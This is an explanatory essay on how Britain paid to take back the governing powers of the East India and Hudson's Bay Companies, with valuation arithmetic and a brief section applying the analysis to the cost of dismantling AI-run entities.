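# Paying to take back delegated powers: chartered company buyouts and the price of dismantling AI-run entities

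## What a state buys when it takes back a company's powers

A chartered company was a business that a monarch or legislature created by a formal grant called a charter. From about 1600 to the early twentieth century, several European states used such companies to trade overseas. The charters of the largest also conferred delegated powers, which are powers of government that a state grants to a company, such as taxing, judging or keeping an army. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) repeats an estimate that the English East India Company came to rule a fifth of the world's population.

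When governments later wanted these powers back, they sometimes took them without paying. In several well-known British cases, they paid the company or its shareholders to give them up, which is called a buyout. Rule by the East India Company, the Hudson's Bay Company, the Royal Niger Company and the British South Africa Company ended in each case with a buyout. It is not obvious what the money was for, because a company that governs a territory also owns property there, has spent money on it, and can obstruct the handover.

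### Why states gave the powers away

Early modern states had neither the money nor the officials to rule across an ocean, and England had no permanent public debt before 1694. A regional trade monopoly cost a ruler almost nothing, and Phillips and Sharman describe it as the easiest and cheapest reward for merchants who would put up the capital and bear the risk. The grant usually came with rights to found colonies, run civil and criminal courts, mint coin, collect taxes, and make war and peace with non-European rulers. A company with its own soldiers did not have to buy protection, and one with permanent capital could survive a failed voyage that would have ruined a partnership formed for that voyage alone.

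*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava 2022) traces how the East India Company gained its powers charter by charter. In 1600 the Company could make laws and punish offenders, so long as its laws did not contradict England's. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian powers. In 1669 it received "Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port and island of Bombay, which Charles II had acquired through his wife's dowry. By 1677 it could mint money.

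Investors would pay for all this only if they trusted the state to leave their capital alone. French kings promised the shareholders of several chartered companies a monopoly, control of management and security of capital, then broke every promise. French company shares became so unattractive that nobles who owed fines could settle them by buying shares. Phillips and Sharman count the broken promises among the reasons the French companies failed, but royal officials also ran the companies closely, so the broken promises don't fully explain the failures. The episode shows why a government with more charters to sell might pay for powers it could have seized.

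### How the powers ended

Many charters ran for a fixed term. The East India Company's first monopoly was granted for fifteen years, and in 1609 James I made it indefinite but kept the right to end it on three years' notice. In a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* dated 1784, Adam Smith compared a new company's monopoly to an inventor's patent, a fair reward for a dangerous experiment as long as it was temporary. He thought that when the term ran out, the state should open the trade to everyone, take over the forts and garrisons, and pay the company their value. Shareholders would receive nothing for the monopoly or the right to rule. Expiry did not necessarily end the company, since, as Smith noted, an Act of Parliament entitled the East India Company to go on trading as a corporation, in competition with everyone else, after its exclusive privilege lapsed.

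Revocation was harsher on owners. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) became the standard account of English law, listed four ways to dissolve a corporation: an Act of Parliament, the death of all its members, surrender of its rights to the king, and forfeiture for neglect or abuse. In a forfeiture, the Crown brought a writ of *quo warranto*, which required the members to show by what warrant they exercised their powers. Land that the corporation held by grant went back to the grantor, and debts owed to it or by it were extinguished.

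The Virginia Company ended this way. From 1609 it raised money by selling shares at £12½, £25 and £50, and according to the Library of Congress' *Evolution of the Virginia Colony, 1611-1624*, it promised investors a dividend after seven years from whatever gold, land or other goods it had amassed. It also made its own laws. The Crown asked the company to submit its charters for reform, the company declined, and on 24 May 1624 the Court of King's Bench gave judgment on a *quo warranto*. According to the record reproduced by Archontology, a reference site on offices of state, the company was convicted of usurping its "liberties, privileges, and franchises", which the king then took into his own hands. A judgment like this leaves no price to discuss, because the court has found that the company had no right to what it lost.

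Forfeiture was politically damaging, however. Charles II and James II used it to seize the charter of the City of London. Blackstone wrote that the proceedings gave "great and just offence", though he thought they were perhaps regular in strict law. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament passed a law that London's charter could never again be forfeited.

Conquest and insolvency ended other companies' rule. The Dutch West India Company began taking territory in Brazil from the Portuguese in 1630 and came to hold half of it, but had lost it all by 1653, partly because powerful Amsterdam shareholders had decided that peace was more profitable than war. The Dutch East India Company spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade for most of the eighteenth century, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Its possessions became the basis of a Dutch colonial empire that the government ruled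 directly.

A state can also gain control when a company is insolvent but has not yet failed. In 1773 the East India Company owed money to the Treasury, the customs and the Bank of England. By Smith's account, it cut its dividend to 6 per cent and asked the government to release it from a yearly payment of £400,000 and lend it £1.4 million. Parliament used the occasion to put a governor-general and council over the Company's Indian settlements, and chose the first officeholders itself. In 1784 the Company was in distress again and, Smith thought, willing to give up its territories. A government that wants to buy powers back cheaply does best to open talks when the company is in distress.

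Blackstone did not list purchase, the remaining route, separately. Legally, a buyout was either a surrender in return for payment or an Act of Parliament that set a price.

### Whether the company had anything to sell

If delegated powers always belonged to the state, a buyout pays a company for returning what it had borrowed. Companies did not see their powers as borrowed, and less so the longer they governed. In a lawsuit of 1683–84 against an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, the East India Company pointed out that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy on which the Asian trade depended. The court found for the Company but traced its monopoly to the king's authority. Citing the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, the court added that a century of possession would give a right.

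Srivastava read the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and argues that after the conquest of Bengal in 1757 the directors stopped treating sovereign power as a privilege lent to them and began to claim it as their own. One piece of evidence is that a petition of 1698 defended the Company's "rights, privileges, and inheritances", while a petition in the crisis of 1772–73 mentioned only rights. That contrast is weak evidence, because in 1783 the directors were again complaining of an attack on their "rights and privileges". Their statements about revenue support the claim better. In 1767 they separated the profits of trade from the taxes of Bengal and denied that the public had any share in the taxes. It helped their case that the right to collect those taxes came from the Mughal emperor, since Parliament could hardly take back a right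 it had never given.

In 1773 Parliament resolved that the Company's territory, army, treaties and civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". The directors replied that they would rather refuse the loan than accept the terms. Lord North, the prime minister, then chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal.

In 1783 Edmund Burke spoke in the Commons for a bill to take the government of India out of the hands of the East India Company's directors. He conceded that the Company had bought its rights with honest money, several times over, but he argued that political power over other people is a trust, which ends when the holder abuses it. The abuse had to be great, habitual and incurable, and to affect something important. By Burke's argument, a government that can prove such abuse owes nothing for the powers it takes back, but one that can't must still answer the company's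 claim that it paid for them.

### Four things a payment may cover

A government that pays a departing company may be paying for the power to govern, including the right to tax, judge and command, as if it were property. Burke and the 1773 resolution would have excluded that power from the payment.

The state may be paying for land and trading assets, such as forts, warehouses, ships, mines and unsold territory. Few people objected to this in principle. Smith, a critic of the companies, would have paid for the forts, and Blackstone described how Parliament, when it needed a private person's land for a road, obliged the owner to sell "for a reasonable price". The difficulty is deciding which land the company owned as a landlord and which it only ruled.

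The payment may reimburse the company for past spending on administration. A company that has built courts and paid police for twenty years can argue that its shareholders funded the working government the state is about to take over. The state can reply that the company also collected taxes and held a monopoly during those years, so any fair account must subtract that income from the costs.

Or the state may be paying for consent. The company's agreement is valuable even when its legal case is poor, because it spares ministers a lawsuit, a long fight in Parliament, and the ill will of officials abroad whose help they need for the transfer. When the East India Company resisted in 1773, for example, its friends in Parliament helped it keep its monopoly and a majority on the governor-general's council, even though it was close to bankruptcy.

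The wording of the Act or deed gives some evidence of which of these the money bought in each settlement, but how the sum was calculated is often a better guide. A sum that follows a valuation of forts and ships is payment for assets, and one that matches the company's past deficits repays it for the cost of administration. If the company kept its land and trade, the money was for something else. Payments for consent and for the power to govern are the hardest to tell apart, because neither side had much reason to record which one the money was for.

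### Shares, dividends and present value

How large a buyout looks depends on whether it is measured against the nominal value of the company's shares, their market price or their dividend. A share's nominal value is the fixed sum recorded for it in the company's books, commonly what the first buyer paid. Its market price is what a buyer will pay for it today. The dividend is the yearly payment to shareholders, which the older companies quoted as a percentage of nominal value.

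The present value of a future payment, or a series of them, is the sum that is worth as much today. For a fixed yearly payment that never ends, it is the payment divided by the interest rate. A right to £10 a year for ever is worth £200 at 5 per cent, because £200 lent at that rate earns £10 a year. At 4 per cent it is worth £250. If the £10 is the dividend on a share with a nominal value of £100, a government that pays the nominal value gives the owner half of what the income is worth at 5 per cent, and two-fifths of what it is worth at 4 per cent.

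The East India Company's figures show how much such a valuation can change. Smith puts its capital at £3.2 million in nominal value. In the 1760s it was paying a 10 per cent dividend, or £320,000 a year. At 5 per cent interest, that income would be worth £6.4 million if it lasted for ever. By the same calculation, the 6 per cent dividend of 1773, or £192,000, would be worth £3.84 million, which is two-fifths less, although the Company still held Bengal.

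The market price of shares in a company that governs can also include the value of a small part in governing. Smith observed that people often bought £1,000 of East India stock, the holding that carried a vote after 1773, merely for influence over appointments in India, and cared little about the dividend. A state that pays the market price therefore pays for that influence too, even if its Act of Parliament never mentions the power to govern.

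### Who had to pay, and the modern case

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Just compensation usually means the fair market value of what the owner lost.

Britain had no written constitution and so no such rule. Blackstone wrote that Parliament gave "full indemnification" to people whose land it took, but he was describing how the legislature behaved. He also called an Act of Parliament "boundless in its operations", and no court could have set one aside because it paid the shareholders too little. British buyouts came out of Acts of Parliament and the bargaining that preceded them, so the sums are what ministers agreed to pay, not rulings on what the companies were owed. An American court, by contrast, must first apply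 a separate body of tests to decide whether the government's act was a taking at all, and then fix the price.

Both histories are relevant to AI-run entities, although neither involved one. An AI-run entity is an organisation in which AI systems make the main decisions, regardless of its owner or legal form. An AI company develops AI systems and is run by people. A freight business whose software sets the prices, chooses the contracts and hires the drivers would be an AI-run entity even if it had never built a model. A laboratory that builds models under human directors is an AI company, but it could also become an AI-run entity if the directors handed their decisions over to AI systems. Most of the debate in 2026 is about AI companies, and its conclusions apply to AI-run entities only where it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems make the decisions.

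The chartered companies differ from both in that they governed, which affects the price. An ordinary business does not govern, however large it is and whoever manages it. Unless a state had first delegated some public power to an AI-run entity, the price of dismantling it would include neither the power to govern nor the cost of having governed. The argument would then be about the assets and about consent.

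## The East India Company, 1833 to 1874

By the early 1830s the East India Company governed most of India and had almost given up trading there. Its main business was tea from China. Its monopoly on that trade and its right to govern India both ran until April 1834, and no party in Parliament wanted to renew the monopoly. Adam Smith's plan for an expired charter would have paid the Company only for its forts and garrisons. Lord Grey's Whig government instead promised the stockholders (called proprietors) their existing dividend for at least forty years, paid from the revenue of India.

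### What each side gave

Charles Grant negotiated for the government as president of the Board of Control, the department that supervised the Company. He presented the plan to the House of Commons on 13 June 1833, in a speech reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The Company would stop trading and hand over all its property and claims, but would go on governing India for another twenty years. In return, its stockholders would receive £630,000 a year.

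Stockholders kept their existing dividend of 10.5 per cent, or £10 10s (£10.50) a year on each £100 of stock, which the Company had paid for forty years. The stock had a nominal value of £6 million. Parliament could not stop the payment for another forty years. After that, it could redeem the dividend by paying a capital sum of £100 for every £5 5s of yearly income. The owner of £100 of stock would therefore get £200, and redeeming all the stock would cost £12 million. The Company had raised new capital on two or three occasions by selling £100 of stock for £200, which helps to explain why £200 seemed a natural figure.

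The plan became law in August 1833 as the *Government of India Act, 1833*. The Company kept possession of its land, goods and money, but only in trust for the Crown, and it lost every claim to profit from them except the dividend. Parliament also ended the Company's monopoly from 22 April 1834 and ordered it to close its business and sell whatever the government of India did not need. The Act's opening words recorded the Company's consent, so in Blackstone's terms this was a surrender as well as an Act of Parliament.

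The £630,000 paid the stockholders for their trading property, their claims against Indian revenue and their agreement not to fight the change. It did not pay for the power to govern, because the Company kept that power, whereas the African companies bought out from 1899 onwards gave it up as part of their buyouts.

Sir Robert Peel, the leading Conservative, interrupted Grant to ask whether Britain would be answerable for the money. Grant replied that the payment would be "totally independent of the finances of this country" and would come entirely from Indian revenue.

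### Bargaining over the guarantee fund

Grant had sent the directors a first "paper of hints" in December 1832. In it he offered the same £630,000, but he left the redemption date blank and backed the promise only with Indian revenue. According to The Spectator, a London weekly, he warned in February that if the Company refused, ministers would ask Parliament to govern India without it. He wanted an answer by 23 March.

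The directors objected to losing the China trade, whose profits had paid the dividend and covered India's deficits. They said the Company would have owed £17 million more without those profits. They wanted further security if the proprietors were to give up all their assets and depend on Indian revenue, which fell short of spending. Grant offered to set aside £1.2 million of the Company's commercial assets as a guarantee fund, later called the Security Fund, and let it grow with interest until it reached £6 million. He also set the redemption date at forty years and offered to let the Company govern India for fifteen more years.

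The proprietors debated these terms at a meeting that opened on 15 April and took seven days. By a large majority they accepted the outline and asked for improvements. They wanted a fund big enough to redeem the whole annuity after forty years, and wanted it to secure the dividend as well as the capital. They also asked for the Company to govern India for twenty years, and for the right to demand redemption if Parliament then took the government away.

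Ministers conceded nearly all of this. According to the Spectator's *News of the Week* for 15 June, the final terms raised the fund to £2 million, used it to secure both dividend and capital, and let the proprietors claim £100 for every £5 5s of income whenever they lost the government of India. (Hansard's report of Grant's speech puts the fund at £12 million, which must be a slip for £2 million.) The directors held out for £3 million, arguing that £2 million could not grow to £12 million in time. Ministers refused, and a majority of the directors recommended accepting the terms, though their chairman and deputy chairman dissented.

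The directors' arithmetic was sound. A fund of £2 million must grow by 4.6 per cent a year to reach £12 million in forty years, while one of £3 million needs only 3.5 per cent. The actual fund grew by roughly 3.4 per cent a year, reaching about £7.5 million by the early 1870s. At that rate £3 million would have become more than £11 million, and the £1.2 million first offered would have become £4.5 million.

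The size of the fund mattered less to India than the haggling suggests. The money came out of assets the Company was already surrendering, and the fund's earnings would eventually reduce India's bill. A larger fund gave the proprietors more insurance but no extra income.

### Why nobody valued the assets

Ministers based the figure of £630,000 on the existing dividend rather than the value of the property. The Company valued its commercial assets at £19 million, and Grant told the Commons that if this was right, there was no reason to fear a shortfall. He called the settlement a compromise and said the accounts were so complicated that trying to examine them would lead only to a long and unsatisfactory dispute.

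Thomas Babington Macaulay, the historian and MP, who had worked closely with Grant on the bill, gave the fullest explanation of the difficulty in *Government of India*, a speech to the Commons on 10 July 1833. The Company was both a merchant and a ruler, he said, and it had never kept the two sets of funds apart. It had used Indian taxes to buy goods for trade, and trading profits to pay for wars. A chest of tea might therefore belong to India, and a fort might belong to the stockholders if it stood on land bought long ago with trading profits. Macaulay compared the Company to a charity's treasurer who had kept the charity's money and his own in one bank account for so many years that nobody could tell whether he owed the charity or it owed him.

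While the Company's tea monopoly lasted, English tea drinkers paid enough to cover both the dividend and the deficits in India. Once they stopped paying monopoly prices, someone had to decide which assets and debts belonged to the stockholders and which to the government of India.

A court could have tried the dispute, but at enormous risk to both sides. Macaulay had seen respectable legal opinions that the commercial assets were liable for every debt the Company had incurred in governing India, which would have ruined the stockholders. The Company's advocates argued that Calcutta was its private estate and that it held the island of Bombay as an ordinary landowner. Macaulay calculated that if the Company's keenest supporters had been right on every point, India would have had to pay £11 million more than under the compromise. He also saw that the Company could not govern India while suing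 it, since every judgment against Indian taxpayers would have raised the price of the rulers' own stock.

Macaulay admitted that he could not prove the terms fair. He thought it enough that nobody could prove them unfair, because both sides had given up a chance of complete victory to avoid the risk of complete defeat. That is a reasonable defence when both parties choose to settle, but ministers and the Company made this settlement without giving Indian taxpayers a choice. Macaulay conceded that India would have to pay the difference if the commercial assets did not cover the debts and the dividend.

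### The case that it was too generous

On 22 June 1833 The Spectator published a detailed attack on the bargain, beginning with the Company's assets. The Company had valued its net commercial property in England at £21 million in May 1829, and the magazine disputed this figure on four grounds. The Company listed its unsold goods, mostly tea, at £5.5 million, but it had priced the tea at double what it fetched in Hamburg or Rotterdam, which exaggerated the total by at least £2 million. It listed East India House and the warehouses at almost £1.3 million, but the magazine thought they would have sold for about a million less. The Company also counted £4.6 million that the government of India supposedly owed to the Company's own trading side, and left out £3.8 million that it owed to its bondholders.

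If all four objections are right, they remove £11.4 million and leave less than £10 million, which is below the £12 million cost of redemption. But some objections are stronger than others. *The Spectator* called the bond debt "clearly a commercial one", while Macaulay believed that the Company had borrowed the money partly for trade and partly for government, and that no evidence survived to show how much was for each. The objection about the tea was easier to check because anyone could look up the price in Hamburg, although that price did not prove what the tea would fetch in London.

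The magazine also counted the pensions of the Company's commercial staff, which the settlement passed on to India. It expected them to cost about £250,000 a year and put their capital value at £3.5 million.

*The Spectator* also objected to the rate of return. At the market interest rate of 4 per cent, £6 million of stock strictly justified an annuity of only £240,000. The paper accepted that the proprietors had long thought of £100 of stock as worth £200 and that a compromise had to respect this. But even £12 million at 4 per cent comes to £480,000 a year, equal to an 8 per cent dividend on the £6 million, and would have saved £150,000 a year at once.

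The government's supporters answered that investors needed more than 4 per cent because a promise backed by Indian revenue was riskier than one backed by British revenue. The prices of existing Indian debt are evidence against this. The Company had borrowed £8.5 million in India at 6 per cent, and this debt was trading at 35 per cent above its nominal value, so a buyer earned about 4.4 per cent a year. Some of another £20 million, borrowed at 5 per cent, also traded above its nominal value, and even a small loan at 4 per cent traded within 1 per cent of it. These lenders had no guarantee fund in London, yet they accepted less than the 5.25 per cent that the stockholders were to receive on £12 million.

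Grant argued in defence that the stockholders gained no income, since they would draw the same dividend as before, from India instead of from trade. He thought any loss to India would be trifling and no more than a fair return for the advantages of the change, chiefly the separation of trade from government. While the Company could rely on its trade to pay the dividend, he argued, it had little reason to watch what it spent in India. The Indian treasury's creditors would also gain, because Parliament would for the first time recognise their claim on Indian revenue. To show that India could afford the annuity, he cited revenue of about £22 million in 1828–29, against a debt of £40 million, and forecast a surplus of about £150,000 in the first year.

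Grant's point about incentives was only partly right. A dividend charged on India gave the proprietors a reason to keep India solvent, but because the dividend was fixed, they gained nothing from governing better than solvency required. Grant also stressed that the dividend was unchanged without mentioning how much safer it had become.

### What the promise was worth

Investors paid more for the stock because of that safety. Just before the plan became public on 25 March 1833, £100 of East India stock sold for £208. Within half an hour of publication it had risen to £223, and by late June it had reached £249. The proprietors held £6 million of stock, so the rise in the first half-hour added about £900,000 to its value, and the whole rise added about £2.5 million.

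The value of the promise can also be calculated directly. The owner of £100 of stock would receive £10 10s a year for forty years and, if Parliament redeemed the stock as soon as it could, £200 at the end. If *r* is the interest rate, written as a decimal, the present value is:

10.5 × [1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^40] / *r* + 200 / (1 + *r*)^40

The first part is the value of the forty dividends, and the second is the value of the final £200. The result depends heavily on the interest rate.

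| Interest rate | Forty dividends | Final £200 | Value of £100 of stock | Value of all the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £207.8 | £41.7 | £249.5 | £15.0 million |
| 4.5% | £193.2 | £34.4 | £227.6 | £13.7 million |
| 5% | £180.2 | £28.4 | £208.6 | £12.5 million |
| 5.25% | £174.2 | £25.8 | £200.0 | £12.0 million |

At 5.25 per cent the stock is worth £200, because £10 10s is 5.25 per cent of £200. Anyone who considered that a fair rate would conclude that the Company was getting no more than £12 million. At 4 per cent, which *The Spectator* gave as the market rate, the stock is worth a little over £249, almost exactly its price in June.

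At 5 per cent the calculation gives nearly the price before the announcement. That match is partly luck, since in early March nobody had yet guaranteed the proprietors forty more dividends or £200 at the end. But it suggests that investors had been treating the dividend as a risky income and now treated it as a safe one. The proprietors became £2.5 million better off without the government raising the payment.

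The dividend had been risky because profits on the China trade were falling. Grant told the Commons that they had dropped from £1.3 million to £830,000 and then to £565,000 over three successive five-year periods. These must be yearly averages, because five-year totals that small could never have covered the dividend, and the last is below the £630,000 needed each year. Investors also knew the monopoly was ending. In the summer of 1832 they paid about £200 for either East India or Bank of England stock, although the Bank's dividend was only 8 per cent. If they had thought the two equally safe in March 1833, when Bank stock stood at £198, East India stock would have sold for nearly £260.

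Macaulay replied that the price in 1833 was the same relative to other stocks as it had been four or five years earlier, before the negotiations made investors anxious. On this view £208 was artificially low, and the rise only restored what the proprietors had lost. Macaulay's earlier price is the better baseline if investors had marked the stock down because they feared that ministers would treat the Company unfairly. But if the stock fell because the monopoly had a legal end date and the trade was earning less each year, £208 was a fair price for what the proprietors still owned. Grant's own profit figures favour the second explanation.

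*The Spectator* called the £2.5 million a "bribe" to the Company to give ministers no trouble. Its estimate was more careful than that word suggests, because it allowed for the general rise in government securities over the same months. Some of the sum may have paid for claims that the Company dropped, and some may reflect the value of the proprietors' votes, since the directors they elected kept control of appointments in India. Even so, £2.5 million is the closest figure available to a market price for the Company's consent.

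### What happened to the dividend in 1858

The Company's twenty-year term of government ended in April 1854. An Act of 1853 let it continue governing without a new fixed term, "until Parliament should otherwise provide". When Parliament ended the Company's rule after the Indian rebellion of 1857, it therefore had no unexpired term to buy out.

The *Act for the better Government of India* (1858) transferred the government of India and all the Company's territories to the Queen. It also transferred the Company's land, money, goods and contracts, except "the Capital Stock of the said Company and the Dividend thereon". The dividend was charged "upon the Revenues of India alone" and remained payable until redemption, and the stockholders kept their rights over the Security Fund.

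The stockholders thus lost the government of India, the largest British possession, without receiving a new payment. They did not need one to protect their income, because the 1833 settlement had already separated the dividend from both trade and government. If the dividend had still depended on either, the Crown would have had to negotiate with them again in 1858.

Under the 1833 terms, the proprietors could demand redemption at £200 per £100 of stock if the Company lost the government of India. This would have been worth doing only if interest rates had risen above 5.25 per cent, since at any lower rate the remaining dividends and the final £200 were worth more than £200 in cash. At 4 per cent, with about sixteen years to go, £100 of stock was worth around £229. The full £6 million was still outstanding in 1873, so the proprietors evidently did not use the right. The government had no equivalent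 right to redeem early when rates were low.

In 1858 the directors received places on the council of the new Secretary of State for India, who replaced the Board of Control. Parliament let them elect seven of the council's first fifteen members from among present and former directors. Each member was paid £1,200 a year from Indian revenue and held office during good behaviour. The directors could not hold up the transfer by refusing to elect anyone, because the Queen could then appoint seven directors herself. The Act also moved the Company's London staff into the new department and allowed compensation for those it did not keep.

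### Redemption in 1874

For the next sixteen years the Company existed mainly to pass the dividend on to its stockholders. Hansard records that on 26 March 1873 the Commons instructed the Speaker to give the Company formal notice that Parliament would redeem the dividend on 30 April 1874, the first date the 1833 terms allowed. Parliament ended the dividend on that date, although *The Spectator* had complained in 1833 that the rate was "virtually in perpetuity".

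The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* let proprietors either exchange their stock for other securities on terms offered by the Secretary of State or wait and take £200 in cash for each £100 of stock. Some proprietors objected that the first version of the bill handed the Security Fund to the government about a year before they were due to be paid. According to Hansard, Mountstuart Grant Duff, the junior minister for India, answered in April 1873 that an amendment had met the main points of this complaint.

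The Company also petitioned the House of Lords to let its lawyers argue against the bill. In 1833, as recorded in Hansard's *East India Company's Charter*, Sir Richard Vyvyan had urged the Commons to hear the Company because Parliament was about to entrust it with the government of India, which made it more than a party to a contract. In 1873 the Duke of Argyll, the Secretary of State for India, told the Lords that the Company had no right to a hearing before a committee, since it was no longer a commercial company and the bill only carried out terms agreed in 1833. It had also lost its power to govern, and Hansard reports that Argyll called what remained "the shadow of a shade". The Act dissolved the Company on 1 June 1874.

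About £7.5 million of the £12 million needed to pay off the stock came from the Security Fund. The government of India borrowed the remaining £4.5 million or so in London at 4 per cent, which cost it £180,000 a year. According to Hansard, Grant Duff told the Commons that India would save £450,000 a year, because this interest replaced the £630,000 annual dividend.

That is correct for yearly payments, but it makes the transaction look better than it was. India had also used up a fund of £7.5 million, which could have earned £300,000 a year at 4 per cent. The real gain was £150,000 a year, the difference between paying 5.25 per cent and 4 per cent on £12 million. *The Spectator* had claimed in 1833 that a fairer settlement would save the same amount from the start.

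Henry Fawcett, the member for Brighton, objected that the £8 million loan bill did not state what the money was for, and that the Indian government already held £23 million in cash. Grant Duff explained the redemption and said that another £1 million would repay other debts and £2.5 million would serve as a reserve. Fawcett lost the vote by 88 to 46.

### Who paid

The stockholders received £37.2 million in total, made up of £25.2 million from forty years of dividends at £630,000 a year and £12 million at redemption. This total counts a pound paid in 1874 the same as one paid in 1834, so it should not be compared with the value of the Company's property at the start. A better figure for that comparison is about £15 million, the value in 1834 of all the promised payments at 4 per cent interest.

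British taxpayers contributed nothing. Indian revenue covered the £25.2 million in dividends and the £4.5 million loan. The £7.5 million from the Security Fund grew from £2 million of the Company's commercial assets, which would otherwise have gone to the government of India in 1834.

Whether India lost by the bargain depends on what the surrendered assets were worth, and ministers chose not to value them. India received about £4 million more than it promised if the assets were worth the £19 million that the Company claimed, but over £5 million less, even before counting the pensions, if *The Spectator* was right about all four items. Macaulay hoped that India would have to pay nothing, but he had no way of knowing, and the people who would pay if he was wrong had no vote in the Parliament he was addressing.

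The settlement also moved the burden of the dividend from English tea drinkers to Indian taxpayers. Before 1834 the monopoly price of tea had paid for the dividend. Afterwards the English could buy tea in an open market, and the dividend became a charge on Indian revenue. Indian taxpayers went on paying interest on the redemption loan after the Company had ceased to exist.

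## The Hudson's Bay Company, 1869 to 1870 and after

The Hudson's Bay Company claimed to own about 40 per cent of what is now Canada, whereas Macaulay had worried about who owned particular forts and chests of tea. The government of the Dominion of Canada, which three British colonies had formed in 1867, doubted that the company owned any of this land. But in 1869 it agreed to pay the company £300,000 and let it claim a twentieth of the best farmland. The company gave up its powers of government and kept its trade.

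### What the charter claimed to grant

Charles II granted the charter in May 1670 to his cousin Prince Rupert and a small group of investors. It gave them the sole right to trade in all the waters inside the entrance to Hudson Strait and made them "absolute lords and proprietors" of the surrounding land, which the king named Rupert's Land. It also gave them rights of government. *The HBC Charter Comes Home* (Moore, 2026) lists among these the powers to set up courts, raise armies and make war on non-Christian peoples.

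Nobody in London knew how far the grant extended. The company took it to cover all the land that drains into Hudson Bay. *Financializing a Junk Charter?* (Tough, 2018) puts that area at 3.9 million square kilometres, more than modern India. After merging with its Montreal rival in 1821, the company also controlled the North-Western Territory beyond, under a Crown licence rather than the charter.

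Opponents could argue that the charter had never covered country claimed by France, because it excluded any land that subjects of another Christian ruler already possessed. The company had also made little use of its powers. For a century and a half it depended on Cree and other Indigenous traders, fought no wars against them and brought in few settlers. In 1849 a court at Red River, the settlement around present-day Winnipeg, let Pierre-Guillaume Sayer go unpunished for breaking the fur monopoly. Sayer belonged to the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. Moore takes the outcome to confirm that the company no longer had the will to defend its privileges. That is a fair reading for the monopoly, but the case did not settle who owned the land.

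### The investors of 1863

By the early 1860s, railway promoters wanted a line across the continent, which would have to cross the company's territory. When they and the Colonial Office pressed the company's governor, Henry Berens, to open the land, he asked, "If these gentlemen are so patriotic, why don't they buy us out." Edward Watkin, the leading promoter, agreed to his price of £1.5 million. The old stock had a nominal value of £500,000, so the owner of a £100 share received £300.

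The buyer was the International Financial Society, an investment bank only weeks old. It sold the public new stock with a nominal value of £2 million, using a prospectus that promised European settlement and mining grants in the south of the territory. Canadian ministers later wrote that stock worth about £1.1 million in the market had become £2 million "by some process which we are unable to describe". Between purchase and resale £500,000 was added, although the company had gained no land and no better title. Of that sum, £200,000 went to the company as new capital, and most of the rest went to the bank, the promoters and their partners.

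According to Tough, the new shareholders hoped for about £5 million for Rupert's Land. That figure was poor evidence of the land's value, because they had bought the stock partly in expectation of a payment. If a government based what it owed on a price that already reflected the expected payment, investors could raise the amount by bidding against each other.

Canadian ministers objected to the new owners' territorial claims as well as their price. In February 1864 a committee of the Canadian cabinet complained that the company was claiming "a vast region not included in their original charter". The committee's report is in the 1865 records of the Legislative Council of the Province of Canada.

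The new owners soon found that they could not use the land without a government. Settlers needed surveys, courts and registered titles, and the company would not pay for these without a prospect of early profit. The Colonial Office refused to create a Crown colony except on terms that the company thought would take away most of the land. In 1866 the shareholders voted on whether to begin colonising the south anyway, with holders of £1,078,840 of stock against and £106,160 in favour. The company's claim to the land was worth most to it as an obstacle to Canada's plans.

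### Going to court or paying

Canada first planned to take over the territory before settling who owned it. In December 1867 its Parliament asked the Queen to transfer Rupert's Land at once, and promised that courts "of competent jurisdiction" would protect any company's legal rights. The Hudson's Bay Company would have had to prove its title in a Canadian court while Canada already governed the land.

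British ministers decided that they could not do this while the charter stood, and Parliament passed the Rupert's Land Act in July 1868. The act allowed the company to surrender all rights "granted or purported to be granted" by the charter, on terms to be agreed, and defined Rupert's Land as all the land the company held or claimed to hold. The company could therefore sell its rights without anyone first deciding what they were. But Canada could not have the land until the company agreed to a price.

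The company asked for a large cash payment, 6,000 acres around each trading post, a tenth of all land that the government disposed of, and royalties on minerals. The Canadian delegates, George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, replied in February 1869 that the charter was invalid and in any case did not cover the fertile country. They compared the claim to a nuisance suit, a weak case that a defendant pays to be rid of. To show how little the claim was worth, they subtracted the company's other assets from the £1.5 million that the investors had paid in 1863. This left £106,431, and they offered £100,000.

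This was a clever use of the investors' own purchase, since the remainder is in effect what they had paid for the territory. But the result depends on the valuation of those other assets, about £1.39 million. If that valuation was 10 per cent too high, the claim was worth £246,000 instead of £106,000.

In March Lord Granville, the Colonial Secretary, gave both sides a set of terms to accept or reject. If either refused, he would have the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for the colonies, examine the company's rights. The company risked losing everything except its posts and trade. The court might also have ruled against Canada and found that the company owned the land, and a long case would have delayed settlement while the United States expanded westward. The shareholders accepted on 9 April.

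The value of a doubtful claim is what it would be worth if proved, multiplied by the chance of proving it. If the territory was worth the £5 million that investors hoped for, £300,000 in cash was a fair price only for a company with a 6 per cent chance of proving its claim. But the shareholders also got land, and nobody in 1869 could say what it would sell for.

### The Deed of Surrender

The company sealed the deed on 19 November 1869. The text, in the Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, sets out three forms of payment. Canada would pay £300,000 when it received the territory. The company would keep its trading posts and have twelve months to choose a block of land beside each one. For fifty years, it could also claim up to one-twentieth of the land in any township the government laid out for settlement in the "fertile belt". The belt ran from Lake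 Winnipeg and the Lake of the Woods to the Rocky Mountains, between the United States border and the North Saskatchewan River.

The company's land in each township would be drawn by lot. The company had to pay its share of the survey's cost, up to 8 cents an acre. It could put off a claim for ten years after the survey, to see how a district developed, but could then choose only from land still unsold. The deed also protected the company's trade from hindrance and its property from any "exceptional tax".

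In return the company surrendered its land and its rights of government together, and the deed did not price them separately. The parties used a formula to value only a stock of telegraph materials, which Canada took at cost price less deterioration. The £300,000 was three times the Canadian offer and a small fraction of what the shareholders wanted, so it looks like a payment for consent. The land the company kept is harder to classify, because the company already claimed to own it. The deed gave it a secure title to a twentieth of the land in exchange for a disputed title to the whole.

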